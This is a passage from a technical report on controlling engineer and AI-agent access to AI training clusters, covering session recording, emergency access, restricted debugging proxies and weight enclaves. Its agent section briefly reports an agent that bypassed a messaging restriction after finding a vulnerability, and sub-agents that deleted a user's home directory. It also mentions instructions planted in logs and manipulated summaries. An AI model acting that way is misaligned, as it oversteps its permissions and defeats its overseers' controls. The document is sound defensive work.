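The software that checks certificates can also have flaws. Before OpenSSH 10.3, someone holding a certificate with no principals could log in as any user who had listed the signing authority in their own `authorized_keys` file. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore warned that a second flaw, involving commas in principal names, could give an attacker root access. According to OpenSSH (2026), neither flaw affected servers where an administrator had set the trusted authority for the whole machine, which is another reason not to let users choose which authorities a node trusts. The fix caused problems for some people who relied on the old behaviour. Myers (2026), in *cert-authority handling in authorized_keys broken*, had issued certificates without principals for years, and a machine running the newer version rejected them.

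OpenSSH now publishes fixes more often, because AI tools are finding many security bugs and attackers can probably find the same ones. Several of these releases will come out during a training run that lasts months. Administrators can normally update the SSH server without stopping the job, but they should first test the new version on a spare node with the same kind of certificate the on-call engineer will need.

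## Recording sessions and handling emergencies

An approval shows who may log in, to which job and for how long, but not what they do once connected, so the operator also needs a record of the session. The record matters most in an emergency, when an engineer may have to log in without approval.

### One session in five records

Suppose the engineer investigating job 7731 opens a shell in one of its containers at 02:14 and does three things:

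1. They run `py-spy dump --pid 4120`, which prints the stack of one rank.
2. They run a script, `collect.sh`, which copies a flight recorder log to shared storage and prints only "done".
3. They start Python and type two lines that load a checkpoint file and print the size of one layer.

| Record | What it contains | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes audit log | `jlee` opened a shell in this container at 02:14 | Everything after that |
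| Shell history | The py-spy command, `bash collect.sh` and `python` | All output, the script's contents and the lines typed in Python |
| Terminal recording | The three commands, the stack trace, "done", the two Python lines and the layer's size | The copy that the script made |
| Kernel-level record | The start of `py-spy`, `bash`, `cp` and `python`, and, if switched on, files opened and network connections | The stack trace, the Python lines and what Python did with the checkpoint |
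| Notebook cell history | Nothing here, but the text of each cell if the engineer had used a notebook | Commands typed in the notebook's terminal, and code imported from files |

*Auditing user activity in pods and nodes with the Security Profiles Operator* (2025), from CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, describes an add-on that fills the gap in the audit log by logging each program that starts in a container. It also puts the ID of the user's original request into the session's environment, so an investigator can match each program to a person. The filters normally keep only log lines with this ID, so operators should test whether a program started without it still appears in the log. On the CRI-O container runtime, privileged debugging containers need an extra setting before the add-on covers them.

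Terminal recording captures what the terminal displays, so it normally leaves out passwords. But a user can hide commands by encoding them, putting them in a script or turning off the display of typed text. Teleport's *Enhanced Session Recording for SSH with BPF* describes a kernel-level mode that records each program with its arguments and each network connection with its destination. It doesn't record file access by default, so it would miss access to the checkpoint in the example unless an administrator turned on the `disk` option.

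Kernel-level records can be too detailed to use. *iSSH v. Auditd* (2012), a project at Los Alamos National Laboratory, compared keystroke logging with Linux's audit system. The keystroke log couldn't show whether someone had edited, moved or copied a file. The audit system kept much fuller records, but they could overflow their directories and caused many false alarms. Campbell's *Open Science, Open Security* describes a narrower set of rules at NERSC, a US government computing centre, covering changes of privilege, network activity and edits to sensitive files. Initial tests found an overhead of about 0.5%. The records keep a user's original login identity even if the user later becomes root.

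A training cluster could add rules for reads of checkpoint directories and for access to another process's memory. Records of network connections won't cover RDMA transfers.

The data platform Databricks offers a detailed audit log that records the text of every notebook cell a user runs. This log is better evidence than the saved notebook, because people edit cells, delete them and run them out of order. *Fine-Grained Lineage for Safer Notebook Interactions* (2020) gives an example in which a user corrects a function but a later cell still uses the old version, because an earlier cell had stored it. An investigator therefore needs the cells in the order they ran.

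Code running inside an interpreter is the largest remaining gap. The terminal recording contains the two Python lines only because the engineer typed them. If they had been in a file, the recording would contain only the file's name. The kernel record would show that Python opened the checkpoint, but not whether it measured one layer or converted the whole file into another format. *PEP 578* (Dower, 2018) specifies the audit events mentioned earlier, which can also report file opens and module imports, among other actions. They have the same weakness here, because the user controls the process. Saving a copy of every script that runs in a session would also help.

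### Keeping records out of root's reach

Red Hat's *Recording sessions* warns that recordings of root are "not reliable" because root can get around the recorder. Root can edit a local recording, or have another service do the work outside the recorded session. If a user had root on a machine, a recording that shows nothing suspicious is therefore weak evidence that nothing happened. On the version of Linux the document describes, recordings also disappear on reboot by default.

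Recording at the broker helps because a user with root on the node can't control the broker. Natko (2025), in *Kubectl-r[ex]ec*, explains how the payments company Adyen does this for Kubernetes. The command that opens a session is easy to log, but later keystrokes travel in a separate stream. Adyen sends sessions through a proxy that captures each keystroke, and the API server refuses any session that bypasses the proxy. That rule doesn't cover direct connections to a node's kubelet.

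Some brokers can't read the traffic they carry. AWS's *Enabling and disabling session logging* notes that its session manager can't log sessions that use SSH or port forwarding, because it only carries their encrypted traffic. An operator who relies on these logs should forbid both on production nodes. A broker has to decrypt traffic to read it, which makes it a more attractive target for attackers. Partly for this reason, Teleport considers recording at its proxy less secure than recording at the node. The broker also can't record what a script does on the node, so the operator still needs kernel-level records.

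Those records should leave the node immediately, like the logs of debugger use. The record of the commands that made the user root, or turned the recorder off, is then likely to survive. The recorder should also send a regular signal, and an alarm should go off if the signal stops.

The operator has to decide what happens when recording fails. HashiCorp's *Session recording* warns, for example, that a broker machine short of disk space may be unable to record. In its strictest mode, Teleport ends the session if it can't send an event. NERSC chose to lose security data rather than interrupt a user. Ending the session is safer when the session can reach the weights, but in an emergency the logging system may also have failed.

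Append-only storage accepts new log entries but blocks changes and deletions until a set date. Each entry can include a hash of the one before, so that altering an old entry creates a mismatch with the next. Someone who controlled the whole store could recalculate every hash, so a separate team should regularly save the latest one elsewhere. These measures protect entries only after they arrive, and someone with root access to the node can still send false ones.

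### Whether recordings catch misuse

The case for recording is that people are more careful when a colleague can replay what they did, and that investigators can reconstruct an incident. In the ByteDance intern case, login records narrowed the suspects to two people, according to the colleagues' account. A session recording might have shown which of them edited the library. Recordings can also help with everyday support, as when NERSC's staff consulted old keystrokes to solve users' technical problems.

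Campbell's *Local System Security via SSHD Instrumentation* describes a modified SSH server that NERSC ran for nearly three years on about 350 machines, with around 4,000 accounts and 52,000 logins a day. The server sent keystrokes and output to a separate system, which looked for suspicious commands. To limit the volume of data, the server stopped recording output after 15 lines or 64 kB until the user typed something else. A set of remote commands took 0.6% longer with the modified server than with ordinary SSH.

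The system identified about three dozen stolen accounts. The recording captured one intruder turning off the shell history, creating a directory named "..." and trying to exploit the kernel. In another case, two intruders logged in to 19 machines but never became root.

Campbell calls the evidence closer to anecdote than to a test, because there was no control group. Nobody knows how many intruders the system missed. The cases also involved outsiders with stolen passwords, who often typed commands that ordinary users don't. A researcher who misuses a debugging session may type exactly what an honest colleague would, so these results are weak evidence about insiders. Google acknowledges in a 2024 description of its production security that detection based on logged commands is reactive and can be evaded.

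The main practical objection is that hardly anyone watches the recordings. If each of ByteDance's 60 or so hangs a day led to a 30-minute session, reviewers would have 30 hours of recordings to watch every day, which is full-time work for about four people. Software can select which recordings to review. Databricks describes grouping notebook commands by session and passing them to a program that checks code for risky data flows. Teleport can use a language model to summarise each recording. But the person under review wrote much of the model's input and could try to manipulate the summary, so a reassuring summary shouldn't replace checks on which files and connections the session used.

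Recordings also contain secrets. Red Hat disables recording of typed input by default because it would store passwords in plain text. AWS advises users to turn off the display of typed text before entering a password, but users can hide commands the same way. Recorded output may include access tokens, training data or a few model weights. Operators should therefore encrypt recordings, log who views them and delete them after a fixed period.

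The privacy objection is strongest when people don't know what the operator records. NERSC let each major group of staff take part in the design and code review, and announced the change to users. Its public notice about the modified SSH server gives credential theft as the reason. A laboratory can also limit the intrusion by recording full sessions only on nodes that hold sensitive weights or data, and keeping simpler login records elsewhere.

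### When engineers may break the glass

Break-glass access is for cases in which waiting would do serious harm and either the normal route has failed or no approver answers. A hung run wastes money on idle GPUs, but it rarely qualifies because the scheduler can usually restart the job and its stack traces may already be saved. An intruder on the cluster qualifies, as does a fault that is destroying checkpoints.

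For its most critical services, Google requires a second person to approve even emergency access. One person may open a shell alone only in a lockout, when staff have no other way in. The same rule would suit a training cluster, because an engineer can often phone a colleague even when the approval software is down.

The emergency credential must not depend on anything that may have failed, such as the company's login system, the broker or the signing authority. Google keeps its lockout SSH keys offline on tamper-resistant hardware. *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues in a book by Google engineers, recommends limiting emergency access to the team that keeps the service running. For failures of the system that normally checks users and devices, it suggests "panic rooms", guarded places from which the emergency connection works.

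On a training cluster, the procedure could work like this:

1. The engineer tries the normal route, notes the error and phones a second person, who opens an incident record, on paper if necessary.
2. They take a hardware key from a safe. The second person holds its PIN.
3. The engineer connects from the panic room, the only place from which nodes accept that key.
4. The node raises an alert and starts recording, both locally and to any log server that still works.
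5. The engineer repairs the normal route first, then does any remaining work through it.

Oracle describes a stricter arrangement for its cloud. One person has the password to the store that holds the emergency key, another has the password to the key itself, and a third manages the machine. Nobody can use the key alone, but one person who doesn't answer the phone can block everyone, so each needs a deputy.

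The alert should give the key, the node, the source address and the time. It should go to the security team and the engineer's team through a paging service that doesn't rely on the cluster. An alarm on the safe provides a second warning if the network is down. If nobody acknowledges the alert within, say, ten minutes, the service should call someone more senior.

The operator should replace the emergency key after each use, as in Oracle's procedure. If nodes trust two emergency keys from the start, the second still works while the operator removes the first from every node. If the engineer had root on a host, the operator also needs to replace the credentials of every container on that host.

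### Reviewing each use

Barrett and colleagues suggest that a team review the past week's break-glass uses at its regular meeting. Teammates know the work well enough to notice when someone repeatedly opens a resource they don't need. But they may be reluctant to accuse a friend, and they can't see a pattern that spans several teams. Google therefore has a central group look for security breaches. For its most sensitive production roles, it also reviews every temporary grant of access by hand.

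Someone other than the engineer and the person who helped should review the session. The reviewer compares the recording with the stated reason, lists every change to the run, and asks what would have made the session unnecessary. If the request links to an incident, a program can also check whether the session touched the job named in the incident.

A few measures show whether the arrangement is healthy. The thresholds here are starting points and not established standards:

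| Measure | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Uses per month | A steady rise |
| Share reviewed within a week | Less than 100% |
| Share in which the normal route had really failed | Less than 90%, which suggests that people use it as a shortcut |
| Uses with the same reason | Three or more in a quarter |
| Time until someone acknowledges the alert | More than ten minutes |
| Time since the last successful drill | More than three months |

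Suppose emergency access to a cluster is used 12 times in a quarter and the team reviews nine of those uses, or 75%. Five of the 12 were to restart the same storage software. A small tool that did only that would remove about 42% of the uses, leaving seven to review. Barrett and colleagues likewise treat repeated emergency access for one task as a sign that the normal tools should offer a safer way to do it.

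If nobody uses the break-glass system for a month, the normal route may be working well, the break-glass system may be broken, or people may have found another way in. A drill tests whether the break-glass system works. To check for other ways in, the operator can compare the nodes' login records with those of the broker and the break-glass system, and investigate any login that appears in neither.

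## Giving a restricted debugging tool in place of a full shell

If engineers keep logging in for the same task, the operator can turn that task into a fixed operation. The engineer requests it through a service and gets the result without opening a shell on the node.

### How a safe proxy works

Google calls such a service a safe proxy. The client names an operation and a target. The proxy checks who is asking and whether policy allows the request, waits for a second person's approval if the operation is sensitive, then sends the operation to the target and logs it. Servers accept calls only from the proxy, so engineers can't go around it. The proxy can also limit how fast changes take effect, so that one mistaken command doesn't restart every machine at once.

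Google's engineers did most administrative work with command-line tools, and adding logging and approval to each tool would have taken a lot of work. Google instead built the Tool Proxy, which runs existing tools on an engineer's behalf. The engineer types `tool-proxy-cli` and the proxy's address before the usual command, and gets back the command's output and exit code.

A proxy restricts access only as much as its policy does. Google's published example contains the line `any_command = true`, which lets an administrator run the company's cluster management tool with any arguments once a lead approves. If an operator wrapped `bash` in the same policy, users would get a full shell, although it would be approved and logged. The example also includes a test that the policy allows a certain command. Operators should add tests that it rejects the commands it is meant to block.

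A proxy costs money to maintain, and engineers lose their tools if it goes down, so Google runs several copies.

### Dumping the stacks of rank 417

Suppose job 7802 runs on 64 nodes with eight GPUs each, so its ranks are numbered 0 to 511. Rank 417 has stopped, and an engineer wants its stack traces. The request contains only the job number and the rank:

1. The proxy checks the engineer's login and confirms that they work on this job or are on call for it.
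2. It asks the scheduler whether the job is running and has a rank 417. The same request for job 7731, the 40-node job described earlier, would fail because its ranks end at 319.
3. It checks the rate. py-spy briefly pauses the process it reads, so the limit might be one dump per rank per minute, and only when monitoring shows that the job has stalled.
4. It works out the location. If the job numbers its ranks node by node, 417 ÷ 8 is 52 with remainder 1, so the rank is the second process on node 52, counting nodes from 0.
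5. A helper program on that node finds the process and runs `py-spy dump` on it.
6. The proxy returns the text, up to a fixed size, and logs the request.

The engineer might learn that rank 417 is waiting for a file while the other ranks wait in a collective operation. Yes-or-no options could add native stacks or data-loading processes to the output. The proxy refuses everything else, including user-supplied process numbers, node names and output paths. It also refuses py-spy's `--locals` option, which prints local variables and could reveal training data or access tokens.

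Linux can't permit py-spy while blocking tools that change the job, so this design gives the `SYS_PTRACE` capability to a helper and never to the engineer. The helper must use its own copy of py-spy, because a researcher could replace the one in the job's container. It should also check just before the dump that the process still belongs to the job, since Linux reuses process IDs.

The helper creates a new target for attackers. Google's proxy acts with the caller's identity and has no high privileges of its own. A stack-dump service can't work that way, because its purpose is to use a permission that the caller lacks.

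PyTorch's debug server already has many of the tools an operator would want. *Distributed Debug Server* lists Python and native stacks, flight recorder analysis and on-demand profiling. But PyTorch warns that the server is experimental, isn't secure by design and belongs only on trusted networks. The training code also sets which tools the server offers, so a researcher who can edit that code can add one. An operator could put a proxy in front of the server that forwards only approved requests.

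### Design errors that security testers find

Doyensec's *Testing Zero Touch Production Platforms and Safe Proxies* lists 15 areas where the security company has found problems when testing such services, but it doesn't report how common each problem is. The table applies seven of these areas to the stack-dump operation.

| Design error | Effect on the stack dump | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Loose arguments | An engineer adds `--locals` | Accept only a job, a rank and listed options |
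| Faulty command parsing | The proxy approves text that the node interprets differently | Pass each value separately, never through a shell |
| Users control the access list | An engineer adds themselves to the job's team | Give another team control of membership |
| Two interfaces with different rules | The web page requires approval but the command-line tool doesn't | Put one check behind both |
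| Careless logging of output | People who can read the log see stacks from restricted jobs | Limit access to logs and delete them on schedule |
| False data in safety checks | A job reports that it has stalled so that its owner can dump stacks | Use monitoring that the job can't alter |
| Simultaneous requests | Two requests pass the rate limit before the proxy counts either | Put all requests in one queue |

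Doyensec also found that operations teams usually drive these projects, so preventing outages takes priority over keeping data secret. Both matter for a training cluster, but a proxy built with those priorities might stop an engineer from restarting 500 nodes and still let them print the contents of memory.

Another mistake is to put harmless and dangerous operations under one permission, as Kubernetes did with `nodes/proxy`. A training proxy should give each operation its own permission.

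### Other ways to avoid a full shell

| Design | What it can diagnose | What it still exposes | How people tend to get around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debug container | Hangs and most faults inside one pod | Process memory, if the container has `SYS_PTRACE` | A more powerful profile or an unapproved image |
| Command allowlist | Whatever the listed tools cover | Everything those tools can read | A tool that starts other programs, or an unsafe argument |
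| Node system without a shell | Faults in services, processes and ordinary networking | Training containers, which may have their own shells | A privileged debug container |
| On-demand profiler | Slow calculations and communication | Timings and the structure of the code | A process or output file that the caller shouldn't be able to name |
| Development copy | Code faults that don't depend on scale or trained weights | Training code | Loading real weights or data |

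The `kubectl debug` command can add a temporary container, with its own tools, to a running pod. This is useful for investigating a hung job because the original processes keep running. The command can also copy the pod, but the copy starts afresh and so loses the hang. In its third mode, the command debugs a node by starting a pod that shares the host's processes and network and has the host's disk mounted at `/host`. Operators should treat permission to use this mode as permission to open a host shell.

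The Kubernetes design document *KEP-1441* (2019) defines profiles that set a debug container's privileges. From version 1.36, the default profile for pods adds `SYS_PTRACE`, which lets users run py-spy but also change the job's memory. The `sysadmin` profile makes the container privileged. `kubectl` applies these profiles on the client side, and Kubernetes' *KEP-4292* lets users supply settings that override them, so the cluster's own security policy has to enforce the limits.

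That policy has to cover debug containers explicitly. Zhang (2023) reported in the security advisory for CVE-2023-2727 that a Kubernetes check on permitted images could miss temporary containers, so a user could debug with an image the operator had banned. Kubernetes fixed the flaw in June 2023. Debugging can also disrupt training, because the temporary container has no guaranteed resources. If it pushes the pod over its limit, Kubernetes may evict the pod, which would stop the whole run.

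A command allowlist is quick to set up because engineers keep their usual tools. But many diagnostic tools can run other programs. For example, gdb can execute code inside the process it examines, so an engineer who may run it with any arguments can change the training job. Matching the text of a command is also unreliable because the same command can be written in many ways. An allowlist that permits only fixed arguments for each command is close to a safe proxy.

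**Node systems without a login shell.** Talos Linux, an operating system for Kubernetes nodes, has no SSH server or shell. Administrators instead use an API to read kernel logs, list processes and connections, and capture network packets. *How to SSH into Talos Linux*, from its developer Sidero Labs, lists the requests that replace common commands.

Even if the host has no shell, `kubectl exec` may still open one in a training container. Kubernetes administrators can also get a shell on the node through `kubectl debug`, and Sidero Labs shows how they can use it to recover lost Talos credentials from a control plane node's disk. Operators should therefore treat every Kubernetes administrator as a potential administrator of the operating system.

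PyTorch (2022) describes an on-demand profiling service at Meta that lets engineers request a profile of a training job through a web portal. The service passes the request to a program on every GPU host running the job, and that program notifies the profiler inside the training process. Engineers get detailed timings without logging in to any host.

Dynolog, an open-source tool, can trace thousands of servers with one command. In Dynolog's example, the caller specifies the process ID and the output file. If the program that writes the trace has broad permissions, a caller could profile someone else's job or overwrite a file. A proxy should instead determine both values from the job ID. The operator also has to enable Dynolog's PyTorch integration before the job starts.

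Engineers can often reproduce a code fault on a development copy, a small job with random weights and made-up data, where they can safely have a full shell. If the production job splits its work along three dimensions, a copy with two ranks along each dimension needs 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 GPUs, or one node.

Engineers can use slower and more intrusive tools there. With `TORCH_DISTRIBUTED_DEBUG=DETAIL`, PyTorch checks every collective before running it. If one rank supplies 10 numbers and another supplies 20, the job stops with an error that reports the mismatch. Without the check, it would probably hang. PyTorch can also open a debugger on one rank while the others wait.

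Small copies are poor at reproducing rare faults. If a hang happens once in 100,000 rank-hours, a 320-rank job hits it about every 13 days, but an eight-rank copy would hit it only about every 17 months. A copy also lacks the production cluster's broken hardware and the trained weights, which some faults depend on. When a copy fails to reproduce a fault, engineers will be tempted to load a real checkpoint, so the development account shouldn't be able to read one.

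### AI agents that diagnose clusters

AI agents, which are language models that can call tools and choose their next step from the results, now do some of this work. At Meta, Liu and colleagues use one to investigate communication timeouts. It traces the ranks back to where they first diverged, as in the hang described earlier. It then explains which condition may have differed between them and suggests a few extra log lines or checks to confirm this. Stored records and source code are enough for these steps, so the agent doesn't need a shell on a training node. Liu and colleagues give no accuracy figures, and the abstract for a Meta talk at the engineering conference @Scale mentions only "strong early results".

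*Teaching AI to Fight Fires* (Mitra, 2026) gives figures, but for an agent that investigates failures in Meta's recommendation services. The agent has handled more than 1,000 incidents. With engineers and the agent working together, the median time from detecting a problem to limiting its effects fell from about 9.5 hours to 3.8. There was no comparison group, so other improvements may have contributed.

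The agent's first hypothesis was right about 40% of the time, but it matched a senior engineer's conclusion about 80% of the time. If both figures covered the same incidents, the engineers could have been right at most 60% of the time, so the figures may come from different sets of incidents. Either way, an agent that acted on its first hypothesis would be wrong more often than right. Most of the benefit so far has come from having the agent propose a cause and a person decide what to do. Meta is beginning to let the agent make low-risk, reversible changes under supervision.

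*Agentic Diagnosis for LLM Training at Scale* (Huang and Gu, 2026), from the chipmaker AMD, describes an agent that works on training jobs themselves. In one case, a job on 24 nodes had slowed by 23% without any error. The agent compared network measurements and picked out four nodes. When the user reran the job without them, throughput rose from 2,520 to 3,287 tokens per second per GPU, almost its original level. In another case, the hardware was healthy and the slowdown came from a change in how the model distributed work among its parts, which a copy with random weights would probably not have reproduced. These are selected successes, and Huang and Gu say several needed repeated attempts.

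AMD's agent has a shell in a container on a login node, where it can't submit, cancel or modify Slurm jobs. This is much safer than a shell on a training node, but the container shares a directory with the host, and people submit jobs using scripts from that directory. Unless the directory is read-only inside the container, the agent could change a script that someone later runs with their own permissions. Separate read-only copies of the logs and code would prevent this.

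### Giving an agent its own identity

An agent that works through a researcher's shell can do everything the researcher can, and the logs may not show which of them ran a command. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites industry guidance that each agent should have its own identity and a specific set of permissions. It also notes that agents often choose a more powerful tool when a weaker one would do.

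An agent with its own identity should still get only temporary permissions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends tying permissions to the current task and requiring explicit authorization for anything more. For example, an account named `triage-agent` could get permission to dump stacks from job 7802 for one hour. The log would record the names of both the agent and the person who requested the investigation.

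Instructions in the agent's prompt can't replace these limits. An engineer interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) described an agent that spent nearly an hour writing scripts, found a vulnerability and bypassed a restriction on sending messages. Another described thousands of sub-agents that lost track of their instructions and deleted a user's home directory. Training code could also write instructions for the agent into the logs.

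Scientific facilities have a similar problem with AI agents that operate instruments. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) recommends that the agent choose a routine and supply values within fixed bounds, while ordinary software carries out the steps. A gateway outside the agent's machine enforces the limits, so they still hold if the agent writes its own script. The stack-dump proxy can enforce limits in the same way for a training cluster.

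The proxy should also remove sensitive fields from the results an agent receives and prevent a sub-agent from getting more authority than its part of the task requires, as *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends. Rate limits matter more for agents than for people, because an agent could request dumps from all 512 ranks within seconds. An agent and its sub-agents should share one limit, so that starting more sub-agents does not increase the number of requests allowed.

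### Faults that nobody planned for

Engineers can object that a fixed list of operations covers only the faults someone has anticipated. Sidero Labs' *talosctl debug* gives the example of a firewall rule that silently blocks a network port. To find the rule, an engineer builds a specialist tool called pwru, temporarily relaxes a kernel restriction, and watches the kernel drop the packet. The standard Talos system doesn't include pwru, and few operators would think to offer it in advance.

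Talos Linux's developers have argued about this. On the project's issue tracker, a user asked for a way to run standard debugging tools. A maintainer replied that people would abuse the feature, and that the project should find out what the API was missing and add it. Talos nevertheless provides a debug shell, which starts a privileged container from any image the administrator supplies. Flatcar, another operating system for running containers, has a similar toolbox with full system privileges.

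The objection justifies keeping a full shell available, but not using one for every hang. An operator can offer narrow operations for common tasks and require approval and recording for the rest. The narrow operations must be quick and reliable, or engineers will ask for the shell out of habit. The operator should also add operations as new faults become familiar. For example, if engineers use pwru to trace blocked ports three times in a quarter, the operator could add an operation that takes a job and a port number and reports where the kernel dropped the packets.

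## Running a cluster that nobody logs into

As an operator replaces common debugging tasks with fixed operations, shell sessions become rarer, and it eventually becomes reasonable to ask whether anyone still needs a shell. Google and AWS have removed most staff logins from parts of their clouds. A draft security standard would do the same for the machines that hold a laboratory's most valuable weights.

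### Zero Touch Prod

Google's Zero Touch Prod project allows a change to a production system only if automation makes it, software checks it beforehand, or a person makes it through an audited emergency route. The safe proxies described earlier are one of its tools.

The project was mainly meant to prevent operator mistakes, although it also guards against malicious insiders. *Zero Touch Prod* (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2019) describes an engineer who means to shut down a service in a cluster without users but shuts it down in a busy one, because of a typo or the wrong terminal window. In another scenario, an engineer writes a quick script to reboot some servers and delete old data over SSH. A wildcard matches too much, and since nobody reviewed the script and nothing limits its speed, it affects every machine at once.

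The risk of a major outage, like the risk of weight theft, grows with the number of people who have access. Czapiński and Wolafka assume that each service needs 14 engineers and that each engineer has a 0.1% chance of causing a major outage. The chance of at least one such outage is then about 1.4% for one team and about 75% for 100 services with 1,400 engineers.

To estimate the project's value, Google's engineers decided which kinds of outage to count, studied a sample of post-mortems (written analyses of past outages) and extrapolated to the rest. They concluded that Zero Touch Prod could have prevented or mitigated about 13% of the outages. Czapiński and Wolafka report that the expected savings were significantly larger than the cost of adoption. The estimate dates from 2019 or earlier and depends on Google's own judgement of what its tools would have stopped.

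Automation makes mistakes too, but engineers have to fix a bug only once, whereas new team members can repeat old mistakes. Google limits the damage by letting each automated system change only what its job requires and by using rate limits like those in its proxies. A separate safety check blocks dangerous actions, such as stopping a service that still has user traffic, and can freeze all changes during an outage.

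Google also checks where a program's code came from, but this doesn't prevent all harm. An engineer who can run only reviewed code could still shut down a service or roll it back to an older version with a known security flaw, so the operator has to control actions as well as code.

### No Persons

In June 2024, Google described its controls for removing human access, which it calls No Persons, or NoPe. On Borg, Google's cluster management system, programs run under identities called production roles. A member of a role can read or delete the role's data and run code with the role's authority. Under NoPe, engineers are eligible for membership but must request it when they need it. A colleague must approve the request, and membership usually lasts less than a day. For sufficiently sensitive services, the request must also refer to an ongoing emergency.

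A related control, Binary Authorization for Borg, checks that programs and their settings come from peer-reviewed code. Most of Google's production workloads use it.

Google removed SSH gradually. It began by sending SSH connections through a central system that recorded and authorized them. It then replaced SSH with whatever each team could manage with:

- Teams that ran a few predictable commands got narrow interfaces that do only those tasks.
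- Teams that couldn't predict their commands got a proxy that checks each one and asks a colleague to approve anything unusual.
- A few teams that work on low-level infrastructure kept a shell, but need approval to use it.

Most Google staff now have no shell on production machines. Development teams can still open one on test machines that don't run production services, and the lockout keys described earlier remain as a last resort.

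### Choosing the least powerful method

Engineers in such a system need a rule for choosing among the permitted routes. Beekley and Bird (2022) describe their team's rule in *How Google SREs Modify Production Resources Securely & Safely*. The team runs security services, and its engineers must use the highest method on a list of four unless they have a good reason to move down. The last column of the table applies the list to a training cluster.

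| Order | Method | Example at Google | Possible use in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Automation | Connecting new machines to the network | Replacing a failed node and resuming from a checkpoint |
| 2 | A tool that guides a person | A test in which someone must press a physical button | Dumping the stacks of one rank |
| 3 | A single command that a colleague approves | Sending traffic away from a faulty region | Running a GPU debugger on one rank |
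| 4 | Emergency access | An incident in which the other methods have failed | Stopping a fault that is destroying checkpoints while the proxy is down |

The team changes a few unusual credentials by hand, with a colleague's approval, because automating this would save only a couple of hours a year. It connects new machines automatically, even though this delays their use by several days, because doing it by hand would cause too many errors.

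After the team began enforcing the list, its use of colleague-approved commands fell by half from the previous year. Nobody on the team has standing access they can use alone. These results come from one team and have no comparison group, but they suggest that a written order of preference can reduce manual work even where good tools already exist.

### AWS and the missing emergency shell

AWS has gone further than Google in some services by leaving out the emergency shell. Its EC2 virtual machines run on the Nitro System, a combination of hardware and software. According to AWS, nobody can log in to a Nitro host or read a virtual machine's memory, and staff do maintenance through a limited set of logged operations. The security company NCC Group reviewed the design in late 2022 (Redford, 2023, *Public Report*).

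AWS also commissioned NCC Group to review its managed Kubernetes service, EKS. *Amazon Elastic Kubernetes Service Platform Architecture Security Review* (Natesan and Leadbeater, 2025) assessed eight claims, mainly about the control plane, the machines AWS runs to manage each customer's cluster. It found the design supported all eight. AWS staff can't open a shell on these machines and can run only approved commands with approved arguments. No emergency procedure bypasses these limits.

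The review lasted six weeks and relied on interviews, documents and demonstrations over a shared screen. The reviewers did no hands-on testing and didn't examine the code that checks commands or the list of permitted commands, although AWS's claim that its staff can't reach customer data depends on both. The review is good evidence about the design but weak evidence about how well AWS has built it.

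For a laboratory that trains on EC2, the Nitro design addresses the risk from the cloud provider's staff but not from the laboratory's own researchers. To keep a customer's own staff out, AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* recommends building a machine image with no interactive access and only trusted software, and making all storage read-only. A training job has to save checkpoints, so its storage can't all be read-only. The laboratory could give the job the write-only storage account described earlier and make everything else read-only.

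### Weight enclaves in the SL5 draft

The strictest published plan for AI laboratories is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft by the non-profit SL5 Task Force. SL5, or Security Level 5, is a term from RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights for protection that could plausibly withstand the most capable states. The plan is designed to counter an opponent with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

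The March 2026 text is version 0.1, a draft that the Task Force expects to change significantly. It is a plan for 2028 or 2029 and doesn't describe a working cluster. The acknowledgements list security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI among the contributors, with a note that those listed don't necessarily endorse the contents.

The draft places protected weight enclaves inside an air-gapped network, which has no connection to outside networks. The enclaves are for "covered models", those that pass a capability threshold the laboratory sets.

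| | Weight enclave | Wider air-gapped network |
|---|---|---|
| Main uses | Training, running and studying covered models | Experiments, development and lower-risk models |
| Code | Only tested and signed code | Code may run before full human review, in confined machines with few privileges |
| Interactive coding environments | Prohibited | Not prohibited |
| Location | One building | Several sites, joined by encrypted links |
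| Outbound data | A hardware limit on bandwidth | No external connections |

The draft doesn't define an interactive coding environment. A notebook is clearly one, and a shell or debugger should count too, because each can run unsigned instructions. The laboratory has to check every script as well as sign the Python interpreter, because a signed interpreter will run an unsigned script.

Thiergart and colleagues also want the accelerators themselves to reject unsigned code. They warn that an intruder could combine approved operations to leak data, and they list as an open question whether anyone can prevent this during training.

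A model starts training with random weights, so it passes a capability threshold only later, if at all. Moving the run to another cluster then would be disruptive, so a laboratory would probably have to start a run inside an enclave whenever it expected the finished model to be covered.

Under the draft, a single training run couldn't easily span several sites, because enclaves may not connect to each other directly and any transfer too large for the bandwidth limit has to travel on encrypted physical media. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, cites Microsoft as linking distant data centres for near real-time training. Thiergart and colleagues suggest carrying updates between sites once a day, but call the idea speculative.

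### A hang inside an enclave

The SL5 draft has no procedure for a hung run, but its rules imply one. Suppose job 7731, the 320-rank run from earlier examples, hangs inside an enclave at 2 a.m.:

1. Signed software in the enclave detects the hang, saves the stacks, flight recorder logs and GPU state, and analyses them there.
2. It sends a short report to the wider network.
3. A researcher reads the report in a secure building. The draft requires every access point to be in one, so the researcher can't do this from home. Two authorized people must be present at all times, and anyone without the highest clearance needs an escort.
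4. If the report identifies a faulty machine, the researcher requests its removal through a fixed operation, unless automation has already removed it.
5. If the report points to the code, the researcher reproduces the fault on a development copy in the wider network, where the draft doesn't prohibit a shell or a debugger. The corrected code then goes through testing and signing before the job resumes from a checkpoint.

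The difficult case is a hang that the saved records don't explain. On an ordinary cluster, an engineer could attach another tool within minutes. In an enclave, the researcher has to write a new diagnostic program and wait for someone to test and sign it. If that takes six hours and the job stays frozen, it uses 1,920 GPU-hours on 320 GPUs, or 57,600 on 9,600 GPUs.

The researcher can restart the job instead, but the new program has to wait for the next hang. If the hang recurs about every 13 days, as in the earlier example of a rare fault, three attempts to catch it would take more than a month.

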